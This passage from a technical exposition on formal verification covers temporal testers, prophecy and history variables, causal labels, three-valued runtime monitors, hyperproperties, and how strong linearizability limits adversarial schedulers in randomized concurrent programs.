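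A fairness condition excludes the wrong values by requiring that *x* be false or *p* be true at infinitely many steps. If *x* is true forever, *p* must be true infinitely often, so *x* is correct. In the last column of the table, *x* is true and *p* is false at every step from 3 onwards, which violates the condition.

This construction is a temporal tester, which Pnueli and Zaks describe in *On the Merits of Temporal Testers*. A tester for a formula is a state machine that reads a trace and outputs, at every step, whether the formula is true there. It has to guess, because the answer may depend on later steps. Pnueli and Zaks require the tester to be sound, so that the output is correct in every run it allows, and complete, so that every trace has such a run. Because of completeness, adding the tester to a model removes no visible traces, so the tester's output is an auxiliary variable.

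The tester's fairness condition depends on its guess, which Abadi and Lamport's condition P5 rules out, so the guess is not quite a prophecy variable in their sense. A tester can therefore guess correctly, in every trace, whether the counter in the hidden-bit example will stop, which none of their prophecy variables could do.

The same method works for the other future operators. For X *b*, the output *x* equals the next value of *b*. For *a* U *b*, *x* is true exactly when either *b* is true now, or *a* is true now and *x* is true at the next step. The fairness condition again requires *x* to be false or *b* to be true at infinitely many steps. Pnueli and Zaks note that "weak until", which also allows *a* to hold forever without *b*, obeys the same rule between neighbouring steps, so only the fairness condition distinguishes the two operators.

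The fairness condition is needed only to make outputs of "true" reliable. If it is enough that *x* is never false when *b* is still to come, Pnueli and Zaks drop the condition and relax the rule, so that *x* must be true in the cases listed but may also be true in others. An output of "true" may then be wrong, but "false" is still reliable.

To handle a longer formula, one replaces the innermost temporal operator and its operands with the output of its tester, and repeats this until no temporal operators remain. For G (request → F served), *x* replaces F served, leaving G (request → *x*). A second label *z* then replaces the whole formula. It is true exactly when request → *x* is true now and *z* is true at the next step. Its fairness condition requires that, at infinitely many steps, *z* be true or request → *x* be false. If requests arrive at steps 1 and 4 and the server answers only at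 step 3, *x* is false at step 4, so *z* is false at steps 1 through 4.

| Step | request | served | *x*: F served | request → *x* | *z*: G (request → *x*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | false | true | true | false |
| 1 | true | false | true | true | false |
| 2 | false | false | true | true | false |
| 3 | false | true | true | true | false |
| 4 | true | false | false | false | false |
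| 5 onwards | false | false | false | true | true |

The trace violates the requirement because *z* is false at step 0. This value depends on the server's failure to answer the request at step 4, and therefore on the entire rest of the trace.

A formula with several temporal operators becomes a set of Boolean variables, one for each operator, with rules relating neighbouring steps and fairness conditions. If the same subformula occurs twice, one variable is enough. The combined tester's description grows linearly with the length of the formula, but its number of states can grow exponentially, since *k* Boolean variables have 2ᵏ combinations of values.

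History variables can handle past operators in the same construction, but a past operator may apply to a formula about the future. For example, O (request ∧ G ¬served) is true if some request so far will never be served. The label for O accumulates a record, as a history variable does, but it records a guess about whether G ¬served is true. Laroussinie and colleagues' automata observe whether formulas about the past are true, guess whether formulas about the future are true, and combine the two for mixed formulas. Lidell and Piterman's automata also guess which subformulas about the past are true, because these may contain future operators, and confirm the guesses from later input.

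### Forward and backward passes

In 1965, Elgot and Mezei proved a corresponding result in automata theory for finite sequences. It concerns rational functions, which convert one finite word into another and can be computed by a finite automaton with output, possibly with guessing. Any such function can also be computed in two passes without guessing. The first pass reads the word from left to right, and the second reads the first pass's output from right to left.

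Suppose the function marks each position of a finite word where *p* held earlier and will hold later. The forward pass adds a bit to each position recording whether *p* held before it. The backward pass starts at the last position, after which *p* cannot hold, and keeps a bit recording whether *p* held at any position it has already read. It marks a position if both bits are true. The forward pass acts as a history variable, and the backward pass replaces a prophecy variable.

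An infinite word has no last position from which to start a backward pass, but *Unambiguous Büchi Automata* (Carton and Michel, 2003) provides a substitute. A Büchi automaton reads an infinite word and accepts it if some run from an initial state visits final states infinitely often. The automaton may have a choice of transitions, so a word can have many such runs or none. Carton and Michel study automata in which every infinite word has exactly one run that visits final states infinitely often, counting runs from all states. The automaton accepts the word if this run starts in an initial state. Karmarkar and Chakraborty call such automata strongly unambiguous in *Ranking based Techniques for Disambiguating Büchi Automata*.

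Carton and Michel proved that such an automaton exists for every requirement that a Büchi automaton can check, including Wolper's example and everything LTL can express. The state that the unique run reaches at step *t* depends only on the trace from *t* onwards, because cutting off the first *t* letters leaves the unique run for the remaining word. The state therefore labels the future with one of finitely many values. The tester for F *p* has the same structure, since for every trace exactly one sequence of values for *x* obeys both the rule and the fairness condition.

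Uniqueness also makes some checks easier. *Equivalence and Inclusion Problem for Strongly Unambiguous Büchi Automata* (2010) shows that checking whether one such automaton accepts every word that another accepts can be done in polynomial time. For Büchi automata in general, this problem is PSPACE-complete.

### What a label on a single trace cannot express

However a label looks into the past or future, a requirement that uses it remains a trace property if the trace determines the label. Given a requirement on labelled traces, one can take all the traces that meet it once their labels are filled in. This is a set of traces, and it describes the same requirement without mentioning the label. The label may have made the requirement shorter, or made it possible to write it in LTL at all, but it cannot make the requirement depend on other executions of the system. The same is true of a hidden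 variable with several possible values, because whether some value completes a trace also depends only on that trace. (This concerns only which traces are acceptable, not whether anyone could know a label's value by the time they needed it.)

Attiya and Enea (2019), in *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context*, illustrate this limit with response times. A bound on the mean response time over all executions is not a trace property, but a bound on the mean within a single execution is. For the single-execution bound, history variables could keep the count and total of the response times so far, as in the averaging machine.

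Suppose the mean response time must be below 5 seconds. System A has two equally likely executions, with response times of 1 and 7 seconds, so its mean is 4 seconds and it meets the bound. System B always produces the 7-second execution and violates the bound. If the bound were a trace property, both of A's traces would satisfy it. The slower one is also B's only trace, so B would satisfy the bound too. Adding labels does not help, because the slow trace receives the same labels in both systems.

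A hyperproperty is a requirement on a system's whole set of traces. Clarkson and Schneider coined the term in 2008. Formally, a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if the system's complete set of traces is one of those sets. Every trace property corresponds to a hyperproperty that allows any set whose traces all satisfy the property.

Many hyperproperties concern secrecy. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025), in *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information*, consider a system with a secret input, a public input and a public output. They require any two executions with the same public input to have the same output, so that the output cannot reveal the secret. Suppose the system copies a secret bit to the output. An execution that outputs 0 does not show the leak by itself, because a system that always outputs 0 could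 also produce it, and the same reasoning applies to an execution that outputs 1. One can detect the leak only by comparing the two executions. HyperLTL, an extension of LTL, expresses this requirement with variables that refer to different traces of the same system.

The complete set of traces does not determine the mean response time if some executions are more likely than others. If A's slow execution had a probability of 9/10 instead of 1/2, the system would have the same two traces, but its mean would rise from 4 seconds to 6.4, which would violate the bound.

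## When a label depends on the future

A requirement is still a trace property even if its labels depend on later steps. But someone watching the system run has seen only the steps so far and may need a label's value now. A simple test shows whether those steps determine it.

Write ℓ(σ, *t*) for the value of a label ℓ at step *t* of a trace σ. The label is causal if it meets this condition:

For all traces σ and τ and every step *t*, if σ and τ have the same states at steps 0 to *t*, then ℓ(σ, *t*) = ℓ(τ, *t*).

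A label is causal if its value at each step is a function of the trace up to that step. A label is not causal if two traces agree up to some step but have different labels there. For example, "the server will answer" is not causal because the server may answer in one trace and crash in another that is identical so far. A history variable defined by Lamport and Merz's recipe is causal because its starting value and each update depend only on states that have already occurred.

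"All traces" can mean all infinite sequences of states or only those that a particular system produces. With fewer traces there are fewer pairs to compare, so a label can be causal for one system and not for another.

### The probabilistic version

Probability theory has a corresponding notion. Suppose the states S₀, S₁, S₂, … of a run are random. A sequence of random values L₀, L₁, L₂, … is adapted to the history of the run if each Lₜ is a function of S₀, …, Sₜ. (If there are infinitely many possible states, the function must also be measurable, so that statements about its value have probabilities.)

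The two notions can differ because probability theory usually ignores exceptions that have probability 0. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the label "heads will come up again" is not causal, since an endless run of tails is possible. But that run has probability 0, so the label is true with probability 1 and counts as adapted in this looser sense. "The next toss will be heads" is not adapted in either sense. The probability of heads on the next toss, given the tosses so far, is adapted because it is always 1/2.

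If an observer sees only part of each state, the label must be a function of what the observer has seen. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, describes a system that displays *p* at every step and may have an error that the observer cannot see. The label "an error has occurred" is causal if it can depend on the whole state, but it is not a function of the observations, which are the same with and without the error.

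### When the value is settled

A label that is not causal may still become known later. The label at step *t* is settled by step *k* if it has the same value on every trace that agrees with the current one up to step *k*. A causal label is always settled by step *t*, for every *t* and on every trace. The table applies this definition to five labels, assuming *p* can be true or false at each step regardless of the other steps.

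| Label at step *t* | Formula | When it is settled | If true | If false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* has held | O *p* | at once | at step *t* | at step *t* |
| *p* holds at the next step | X *p* | after one step | at step *t* + 1 | at step *t* + 1 |
| *p* will hold | F *p* | only if true | when *p* first holds, from *t* onwards | never |
| *p* will always hold | G *p* | only if false | never | when *p* first fails, from *t* onwards |
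| *p* holds infinitely often | G F *p* | never | never | never |

Only "*p* has held" is causal. The label "*p* will hold" at step *t* is undetermined for as long as *p* has been false since *t*. "*p* holds infinitely often" has the same value at every step of a trace, and that value does not depend on any finite number of steps.

### Three-valued verdicts

The same distinctions matter in runtime verification, where a program called a monitor watches a running system and reports whether the system has met or violated a requirement. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, give an LTL formula one of three values after each finite sequence of states:

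- true, if every infinite continuation satisfies the formula;
- false, if no infinite continuation satisfies it;
- "?", in all other cases.

If a formula has only future operators, its label at step *t* is settled by step *k* exactly when a monitor started at step *t* has output true or false by step *k*.

One of their examples concerns C++ programs, which initialize some objects in an undefined order before the main function begins. A thread that starts during this phase may use an object that does not exist yet. The requirement ¬spawn U init therefore forbids starting a thread before initialization is complete. The monitor outputs "?" until a thread starts or initialization finishes, then false if the thread started first and true if initialization finished first.

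To build a monitor, Bauer and colleagues translate the formula and its negation into Büchi automata. For each state of each automaton, they check whether the automaton can accept at least one infinite word from that state. The verdict is false if the formula's automaton cannot accept any continuation of the input so far, and true if the negation's automaton cannot. Combining the two automata gives a deterministic finite-state machine, though its size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The machine's state is a history variable, so the verdict depends only on the input so far, even when the truth of the formula depends on future input.

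One cannot compute the verdict on a formula from the verdicts on its parts, as one can with truth values. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* illustrates this with F *a* ∨ F ¬*a*, which is true on every trace because *a* is either true or false at the first step. Before the first step, the verdict on each half is "?", but the verdict on the whole formula is true. For F *b* ∨ F ¬*c*, the verdict on each half is also "?", and so is the verdict on the whole. Temporal testers avoid this problem by guessing a truth value for each part, so one can build a tester from smaller ones, which Pnueli and Zaks consider the main advantage of testers.

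### Monitorability

Bauer and colleagues call a finite sequence "good" if it gives the verdict "true", "bad" if it gives the verdict "false", and "ugly" if no finite continuation can give either verdict. A formula is monitorable if it has no ugly sequences. F *p* and G *p* are monitorable, but G F *p* is not, because every finite sequence is ugly for it.

*Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) also distinguishes which verdicts remain possible. A monitor can confirm F *p* but never refute it, and can refute G *p* but never confirm it. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) presents Peled and Havelund's classification of properties by whether finite observations can always, sometimes or never confirm them, and whether they can refute them. Finite observations can sometimes confirm X *p* ∨ G F *p*. If *p* holds at the next step, the formula is true. Otherwise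 it depends on whether *p* holds infinitely often, which no finite observation can settle.

A formula can be monitorable even if some traces never produce a verdict. Bauer and colleagues give the example ((*p* ∨ *q*) U *r*) ∨ G *p*. As long as the verdict is "?", a step with *r* would make the formula true, and a step with none of the three propositions would make it false, so the formula is monitorable. But the formula is true if only *p* holds at every step and false if only *q* does, and the monitor outputs "?" forever in both cases. Monitorability is therefore much weaker than causality, since it requires only that a verdict always remain possible.

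### Why no record of the past is enough

For a correct label that says whether *p* will hold, the argument has three premises:

1. The system has two traces that are identical up to step *t*, and *p* holds at some later step in one but at no step from *t* onwards in the other.
2. A correct label is true at step *t* in the trace where *p* will hold and false at step *t* in the other.
3. A function of the trace up to step *t* has the same value in both, because its input is the same.

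Any rule that computes the label only from the past is therefore wrong at step *t* in at least one of the two traces, regardless of its memory or computation time. Adding a coin toss whose outcome does not depend on the future does not help, because the rule still gives "true" with the same probability in both traces. To always be correct, it would need probability 1 in one trace and 0 in the other.

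A prophecy variable can have several acceptable values on the same trace, for example when no later step tests its prediction. The argument then requires two traces that agree up to step *t* and have no acceptable value in common. The undo example has such a pair, because processing the input 3 and undoing it require different predictions.

### The guess as part of the present state

In the extended model, a prophecy variable already has its value at step *t*, so the value belongs to the present. If traces include the variable, two traces that agree up to step *t* also agree on its value there, so the variable passes the test for causality.

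However, a later step determines whether the guess is correct. When the machine in the undo example receives the 3, the extended model allows both *p* = *do* and *p* = *undo*, and nothing that has happened so far favors either. If the machine then undoes the 3, the guess *do* would be wrong, but the model contains no such trace because an undo step requires *p* = *undo*. In every remaining trace, the guess was correct from the start.

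Someone who observes the original machine doesn't see *p* and has to supply its value. For the original traces, the correct value is not causal, because it depends on later steps. Without the rule that excludes wrong guesses, a guessed *p* would be an arbitrary bit, unrelated to what the machine does next.

For some labels, a wrong guess cannot be detected at any single step. In the tester for F *p*, for example, only the fairness condition, which concerns the infinite trace, rules out a guess that stays "true" forever when *p* never holds.

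### Systems with only one possible future

In a deterministic system, the trace so far has only one continuation, so the first premise fails. Every label is then causal given the model, because the past determines the whole trace. For example, a clock that never stops will show 12 again, so its designer can label every step "will show 12 again" without guessing. If an agent or a user chooses some of the steps, the past determines the future only if the model also fixes those choices.

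A label can become settled early even if the system is not deterministic. In another of Bollig's examples, a system displays *p* for some time, then produces either an event *r* or an error *e*, and displays *p* forever afterwards. Once *r* occurs, an observer who knows this model can confirm that no error will occur, because the system never produces both events. Until then the verdict is "?". An observer without the model could never rule out a future error.

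Such conclusions are only as reliable as the model. Bollig distinguishes systems with an accurate model from those whose model leaves out or hides details, and from "black boxes" with no reliable model. An observer of a black box has no grounds for ruling out any continuation.

A label can also be causal even if no one can compute it, because causality requires only that the information be available. For example, "the program will halt" is a function of a deterministic program's starting state, including its input, but no algorithm computes this function for all programs.

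### Waiting for the answer

If a label looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, one can wait and record its value later. For example, the value of X *p* at step *t* is the value of *p* at step *t* + 1. In general, if a label is always settled within *d* steps, one can define a causal label whose value at step *t* is the old label's value at step *t* − *d*.

A fixed delay does not work for F *p*. For any delay *d*, two traces can be identical up to step *t* + *d*, with *p* first holding after that step in one and never holding in the other. For example, waiting five steps is always enough to tell whether the server will answer within five steps, but no fixed wait is always enough to tell whether it will answer eventually.

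Bollig's systems with hidden errors show a similar difference. In one, *r* first appears exactly two steps after an error and never appears without one, so a label for the error is available two steps later. In another, *r* also follows every error, but any finite number of ordinary steps can come between them. The observer eventually learns of every error, but no fixed delay is always long enough.

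If a system has finitely many possible states and allows every infinite trace whose finite beginnings are all allowed, then a label that is eventually settled on every trace must have a bounded delay. Otherwise the label at some step *t* could remain open for arbitrarily long, and by König's lemma there would be an infinite trace on which it is never settled. This result does not apply to the system with either *r* or *e*, because that system can display *p* for any finite time but not forever.

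Even a bounded delay can matter, because a refinement mapping has to compute the specification's state at step *t*. It can use a value from step *t* + 1 only if the specification can also act later. The stuttering variable in the undo example made this possible by postponing the specification's input step. Reinforcement learning can likewise delay a reward until a later step, when the information is available.

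### Predicting an impossible step

Adding a prophecy variable can destroy machine closure, the property that every finite run of the state machine can be extended to an allowed trace. Lamport and Merz show this with a number *x* that starts at 0 and increases by 1 at each step. They pretend that the machine has a second action whose condition is "false", so it can never occur. A prophecy variable *p* predicts the next action, either *go* (the increase) or *stop* (the impossible action).

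If *p* becomes *stop*, the machine can only stutter, because it can neither increase *x* nor take the impossible action. This is harmless if the original specification lets the counter halt at any time. But if a supplementary property requires *x* to keep increasing forever, no allowed trace can begin by going from *x* = 0 with *p* = *go* to *x* = 1 with *p* = *stop*, even though the state machine permits that step. The visible traces are still the same, since *x* can count forever while *p* always equals *go*.

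A requirement that something must keep happening thus now forbids a particular move, setting *p* to *stop*. Lamport and Merz's paper on TLA+ gives a similar example, in which a variable predicts the next integer a system will send. If the variable can also predict a non-integer value, a requirement that the system never halt also forbids that prediction.

History variables cannot cause this problem. Removing the history variable from any finite run of the extended machine gives a finite run of the original. If the original is machine closed, that run can be extended to an allowed trace, and by H4 the history variable has suitable values for the rest of that trace.

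Machine closure can fail even when the prediction isn't absurd. Suppose a server may answer a request or crash permanently, and a tester labels each step with whether the server will answer. The tester may output "true" when the request arrives and keep outputting "true" after the crash. Its rule then requires "true" at every later step, but its fairness condition forbids that. The state machine therefore allows this finite run, but no allowed trace extends it.

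Lamport and Merz call such a specification "weird" but consider the weirdness "harmless". They explain that a specification is a condition that a complete trace meets or fails, not a procedure for generating traces. Someone generating a trace of the extended counter step by step could set *p* to *stop* and then be unable to continue in a way that satisfies the supplementary property. In the paper on TLA+, they write that specifications without machine closure should never be used to describe how a system works, because the next-state relation then does not show which steps are really possible.

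Their reassurance therefore holds only if the extended specification is used solely to verify the original one, because then no one has to build or run a system that makes the prediction. If a running system uses the value of *p*, this justification no longer applies.

### "Will" and "can"

"The goal will be reached" is easy to confuse with "the goal can still be reached". The first is true at step *t* if the actual trace reaches the goal at step *t* or later. The second is true if at least one trace of the system that matches the actual one up to step *t* does so. Branching-time logics, which describe the different ways a run may continue, write the second statement as EF goal.

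A label defined by what "can" happen is causal given a model of the system. Two traces that agree up to step *t* have the same possible continuations, so the label has the same value in both. The table compares two runs of a server that has one request and may wait, answer or crash permanently. The server answers in one run and crashes in the other.

| Step | Run that ends in an answer | Will answer | Can answer | Run that ends in a crash | Will answer | Can answer |
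|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | request arrives | true | true | request arrives | false | true |
| 2 | server waits | true | true | server waits | false | true |
| 3 | server answers | true | true | server crashes | false | false |

The runs are identical at steps 1 and 2, but "will" already differs there. "Can" differs only at step 3, when the server does something different.

The three-valued verdicts fit this distinction if one considers only continuations that the model allows. The verdict on "the server will answer" is true once every continuation includes an answer, false once the server can no longer answer, and "?" while an answer is possible but not certain. Without a model, an observer learns nothing from the fact that the server can answer, because any finite sequence has some continuation in which it does.

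If the model is machine closed, searching the state machine for a path from the current state to the goal is enough to determine "can", because any such path is part of an allowed trace. Without machine closure, the search may find paths that no allowed trace follows. In the counter example, it would find that *p* can become *stop*, although this never happens in an allowed trace. TLA+ has a built-in label, ENABLED *A*, for a single step. It is true in a state if an *A* step is possible from there.

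"Can" does not replace "will" in a requirement. If the server waits forever, it can answer at every step but never does.

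## Why a correct guess can change probabilities and strategies

Adding a prophecy variable leaves the visible traces unchanged, but two systems with the same visible traces can still differ in what someone who controls them can achieve. *Prophecy Variables in Separation Logic* (Jung, Lepigre and colleagues, 2019) motivates prophecy variables with an eager coin and a lazy coin, which are enough to show this difference.

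### An early coin and a late coin

The eager coin fixes its hidden value *c* (0 or 1) when it is created, and the lazy coin fixes it when it is first read. Suppose a client creates a coin, draws a fair random bit *b*, and then reads the coin. An observer sees *b* and then *c*. Either coin can produce all four combinations of *b* and *c*, so the possible visible traces are the same.

Only *b* is random. Each coin's code allows *c* to be 0 or 1, and something else, such as hardware timing or an attacker, determines which. A scheduler is a strategy that makes such choices based on what has happened so far. The table lists the four rules a scheduler could follow without randomizing.

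| Scheduler's rule | *c* if *b* = 0 | *c* if *b* = 1 | Probability that *b* = *c* | Works with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | both coins |
| Always choose 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | both coins |
| Copy *b* | 0 | 1 | 1 | late coin only |
| Choose the opposite of *b* | 1 | 0 | 0 | late coin only |

Randomizing doesn't help with the early coin. The scheduler chooses before the client draws *b*, so if it chooses 1 with probability *q*, its choice matches *b* with probability *q*/2 + (1 − *q*)/2 = 1/2. With the late coin, the scheduler can copy *b* with any probability *m* from 0 to 1 and choose the opposite otherwise, so its choice matches *b* with probability *m*.

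We can still prove that the late coin implements the early one by adding a prophecy variable *p* that guesses, when the coin is created, what the read will choose. The proof is correct because every outcome of the late coin is also a possible outcome of the early coin.

Now suppose the scheduler copies *b*. The correct value of *p* is 0 in the run where *b* turns out to be 0 and 1 in the run where *b* turns out to be 1, so no rule that sets *p* at creation is correct in both. If the scheduler has to choose *p* at creation, *p* is independent of *b*. The read must return *p*, so the probability of a match is 1/2 again. Adding *p* therefore removes the copying strategy, even though it doesn't remove any trace.

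The early coin also implements the late one, and the proof needs no prophecy because the mapping doesn't have to use *c* until the read. A scheduler for the late coin can imitate any scheduler for the early coin by making the same choice at creation, remembering it, and applying it at the read. If *c* came from a fair toss instead of the scheduler, *b* and *c* would match with probability 1/2 for both coins.

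The gap widens when the program makes repeated choices. Jung and colleagues also consider a coin that a program can toss repeatedly, with a "clairvoyant" specification that lists all the coin's future values at creation. Suppose the client draws a fair bit before each of *k* tosses. If the list were fixed at creation, all *k* bits would match the tosses with probability 1/2ᵏ. But the actual code chooses each value at the toss, so a scheduler can make all of them match with certainty.

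### Linearizability and random choices

In concurrent programs, the scheduler usually controls the order of operations. Each operation on an atomic object happens in a single step, while operations on a linearizable object only have to appear that way to its users. Programmers often reason about a program as if its objects were atomic, then run it with linearizable implementations. This is sound for safety requirements on single traces.

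Replacing atomic objects with linearizable implementations does not always preserve probabilities. *Linearizable Implementations Do Not Suffice for Randomized Distributed Computation* (Golab, Higham and Woelfel, 2011) gives examples in which well-known implementations, including snapshots, change the probability distributions that an adversary can produce. An adversary is a scheduler that tries to bring about a bad outcome. A strong adversary sees the result of each random choice immediately but cannot see future results. In the definition given by *Blunting an Adversary Against Randomized Concurrent Programs with Linearizable Implementations* (Attiya, Enea and Welch, 2021), if two sequences of random results agree on the first *m* results, the adversary must produce the same execution for both until the next random choice. This condition is much like the one for causal labels.

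Golab and colleagues proposed a stricter condition, strong linearizability. It requires a function *f* that assigns to every execution a sequential order of its operations, such that if an execution *e* is a prefix of *e*′, then *f*(*e*) is a prefix of *f*(*e*′). As the execution continues, *f* can only add operations to the end of the order. They proved that a strong adversary gains no power when strongly linearizable objects replace atomic ones.

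The snapshot algorithm from the discussion of prophecy variables fails this condition. When the writer *w* finishes, its write must already be in the order, but whether the read belongs before that write still depends on what another writer *u* does next. An adversary can therefore wait until *w* has finished and the program has drawn a random bit before deciding whether *u* writes in time.

### Refinement that preserves strategies

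Attiya and Enea ask which form of refinement avoids this problem. They consider deterministic schedulers, which determine every step of the object but not the results of the program's random choices. An object O₁ strongly refines an object O₂ if, for every program and every deterministic scheduler that runs it with O₁, some deterministic scheduler that runs it with O₂ produces the same set of program traces.

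The coins show why the definition compares one scheduler at a time. Without a scheduler, both coins have the same four traces, so they satisfy the same hyperproperties, which are requirements on the complete set of traces. If we write each outcome as (*b*, *c*), the copying scheduler reduces the late coin's set to {(0, 0), (1, 1)}. A deterministic scheduler reduces the early coin's set to either {(0, 0), (1, 0)} or {(0, 1), (1, 1)}. The hyperproperty "in some trace, *b* and *c* differ" therefore holds for the early coin under every deterministic scheduler but fails for the late coin under the copying scheduler.

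Attiya and Enea proved that O₁ strongly refines O₂ if and only if there is a forward simulation from O₁ to O₂ whose observable actions are the calls and returns. If there is such a simulation, a scheduler for O₂ can track what the given scheduler would do with O₁ and respond to each step of O₁ with the matching steps of O₂, leaving the program's actions unchanged.

The proof of the converse uses a program that outputs, before each step of the object, a prediction of which sequences of calls and returns will still be possible after that step. It also uses a scheduler for O₁ that makes every prediction correct. By strong refinement, some scheduler for O₂ produces the same predictions. The states of the two objects can therefore be matched step by step from the start, which gives a forward simulation.

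There is no forward simulation from the late coin to the early one because, as in the ten-digit example, the late coin can still show a value other than the one the early coin has already fixed.

Strong refinement preserves every hyperproperty that holds under all deterministic schedulers. It also preserves probabilities, because only the program's random choices remain undetermined, and their probabilities do not depend on the object. If O₂ is atomic, strong refinement is the same as strong linearizability.

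The equivalence concerns finite traces. *On Strong Observational Refinement and Forward Simulation* (2021) shows that a forward simulation does not guarantee strong refinement when traces can be infinite. A forward simulation may match an internal step with no step, so it can match an infinite run with one that stops. The paper proposes a stricter "progressive" forward simulation that does guarantee strong refinement, and leaves open whether strong refinement always implies that a progressive forward simulation exists.

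### A stack that leaks a secret

A stack returns the most recently added element first. In Attiya and Enea's example, one thread pushes 0 onto a shared stack and then pops an element, while another thread does the same with 1. After both pushes have finished, a third thread pushes 2 and then reads a secret bit. The program is secure if no scheduler can make a particular thread always pop the value of the secret bit.

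With an atomic stack, the program is secure. If a thread pops before the third thread pushes 2, the program has not yet read the secret, so the popped element cannot depend on it. If a thread pops after that push, it gets 2, unless the other thread has already taken the 2, in which case it gets whichever of 0 and 1 went onto the stack last. The order of those two pushes was fixed before the program read the secret, so the popped element can match at most one of the secret's two values.

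A linearizable stack by Afek and colleagues keeps its elements in an array, with a counter for the first unused position. A pop reads the counter, searches backwards from there and takes the first element it finds. A scheduler can exploit this as follows:

1. Let the threads push 0 and then 1.
2. Let both pops read the counter, and pause them.
3. Let the third thread push 2 and read the secret.
4. If the secret is 1, resume the first thread, which takes the 1. If the secret is 0, resume the second thread, which takes the 1 and leaves the 0 for the first thread.

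Neither pop finds the 2, because both start searching below it. The first thread's element therefore always equals the secret, and anyone who can see that element learns the secret.

Each run is still linearizable, since both pops can take effect before the third thread pushes 2. But the order of the pops depends on a secret that the program reads later. A proof that this stack implements the atomic one has to predict that order, just as the proof about the late coin has to predict *c*.

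When no strongly linearizable implementation is available, Attiya and Enea suggest reasoning with a specification that leaves more choices open. For snapshots, their specification takes several instantaneous snapshots during a read and returns any one of them. This is close to the intermediate specification that Lamport and Merz reached by adding a history variable. The history-variable half of Lamport and Merz's proof corresponds to a forward simulation and so preserves probabilities, but the half that uses a prophecy variable to choose the snapshot in advance does not. Similarly, the leaking stack strongly refines a specification that keeps its elements in a partial order.

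### The ABD register

Attiya and colleagues calculate how much an adversary can gain from ABD, an algorithm by Attiya, Bar-Noy and Dolev. ABD implements a register, which is a variable that several processes can read and write. The processes communicate by messages and may crash, and each keeps a copy of the value with a timestamp.

Every operation begins with a query phase, in which the process asks all processes for their copies, waits for a majority to reply, and picks the reply with the largest timestamp. In the update phase, a reader sends the value it found to all processes, and a writer sends its new value with a larger timestamp. The timestamps determine the order of the operations, so an operation's place is settled only when its query phase ends.

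The example program has three processes and two registers, R and C. Process 0 writes 0 to R. Process 1 writes 1 to R, then tosses a fair coin and writes the result to C. Process 2 reads R twice and then reads C. If the first read of R returned the coin's result and the second returned the opposite value, Process 2 loops forever. Otherwise it terminates.

With atomic registers, process 2 terminates with probability at least 1/2 under any adversary. Process 1 writes to R before it tosses the coin. If process 0 wrote before process 1, process 2 can read 0 and then 1, but not 1 and then 0. If process 0 writes after process 1, only the reverse order is possible. In both cases, only one result of the toss allows process 2 to loop.

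With ABD, a strong adversary can leave the order of the two writes undecided until after the toss. With three processes, each query phase needs two replies. Before the toss, the adversary lets process 0's write and process 2's first read each receive one reply, containing the initial value. Process 1 completes its write with timestamp (1, 1), where the second number identifies the process and breaks ties. After the toss, the adversary chooses the remaining replies based on the result.

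| | Coin shows 0 | Coin shows 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Second reply to process 0's write | initial value, from process 2 | 1, from process 1 |
| Timestamp of process 0's write | (1, 0), before process 1's | (2, 0), after process 1's |
| First read by process 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Second read by process 2 | 1 | 0 |

Process 2 loops in both cases, so its probability of terminating falls from at least 1/2 to 0.

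No strongly linearizable version of ABD is possible in this setting, so Attiya and colleagues instead add randomness to the implementation. Each operation repeats its query phase *k* times and then picks one of the results at random. Repeating a query is harmless because it does not affect what other processes do. The coin toss can overlap with only one of an operation's query phases, and the adversary can gain only if the operation uses that phase's result.

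Suppose *k* = 2. Process 0's write and process 2's first read each have at least a 1/2 probability of using a query phase that does not overlap with the toss. With probability at least 1/4, both do, and the adversary then has no more power than with atomic registers. Process 2 therefore terminates with probability at least 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. Attiya and colleagues raise the bound to 3/8 by analyzing this program case by case.

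They also prove a general bound. Let *A* be the highest probability of a bad outcome that an adversary can achieve with atomic objects, and *L* the highest with the original implementations. If the program has *n* processes and makes at most *r* random choices, then for *k* > *r* the probability of a bad outcome is at most

*A* + [1 − ((*k* − *r*)/*k*)ⁿ⁻¹] × (*L* − *A*).

In the example, *A* = 1/2, *L* = 1, *n* = 3 and *r* = 1, so the bound on the probability of looping is 7/8 for *k* = 2, about 0.60 for *k* = 10 and about 0.51 for *k* = 100. More repetitions bring the bound closer to the atomic value of 1/2 but slow down every operation. If *k* is no larger than *r*, the theorem guarantees no improvement. The method also needs an initial phase that an operation can safely repeat, which is hard to find for queues and stacks.

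### A hierarchy of implementations

Researchers can also use forward simulation to compare implementations with each other. In *A Forward Simulation-Based Hierarchy of Linearizable Concurrent Objects*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) place one object below another if there is a forward simulation from the lower object to the higher one. Objects that simulate each other share a position. The linearizable objects for a given specification form a bounded lattice, so there is a highest and a lowest position, and any two positions have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. If every operation must also finish, Wang and colleagues prove only the part about upper bounds, because their construction for lower bounds can run forever.

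The object at the top stores the complete history and, at each operation, chooses any order that fits the history and the values already returned, though it can choose a different order later. An object is linearizable exactly when there is a forward simulation from it to this top object. A linearizability proof that uses the top object as its specification therefore never needs a prophecy variable. But by Attiya and Enea's theorem, the top object gives schedulers at least as much freedom as any linearizable implementation, so probabilities calculated for an atomic object need not hold for the top object.

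Wang and colleagues show that Herlihy and Wing's queue is strictly below another linearizable design, the time-stamped queue. They checked the proofs with the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL. For finite traces, replacing a time-stamped queue with Herlihy and Wing's therefore gives an adversary no new options, but the opposite replacement gives an adversary new options in at least one program.

### Games in which one player needs the future

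A similar problem arises when a computer checks hyperproperties of the form "for every trace there is a trace". Implementation has this form, because every trace of S₁ needs a complete trace of S₂ that looks the same to an observer. *Prophecies all the Way* (Winter and Zimmermann, 2025) uses another example, generalized noninterference, to introduce the subject. This property requires that for any two executions there is a third in which a user without clearance sees the same things as in the first, while the secret inputs are those of the second. Whatever the user sees is then compatible with any secret inputs.

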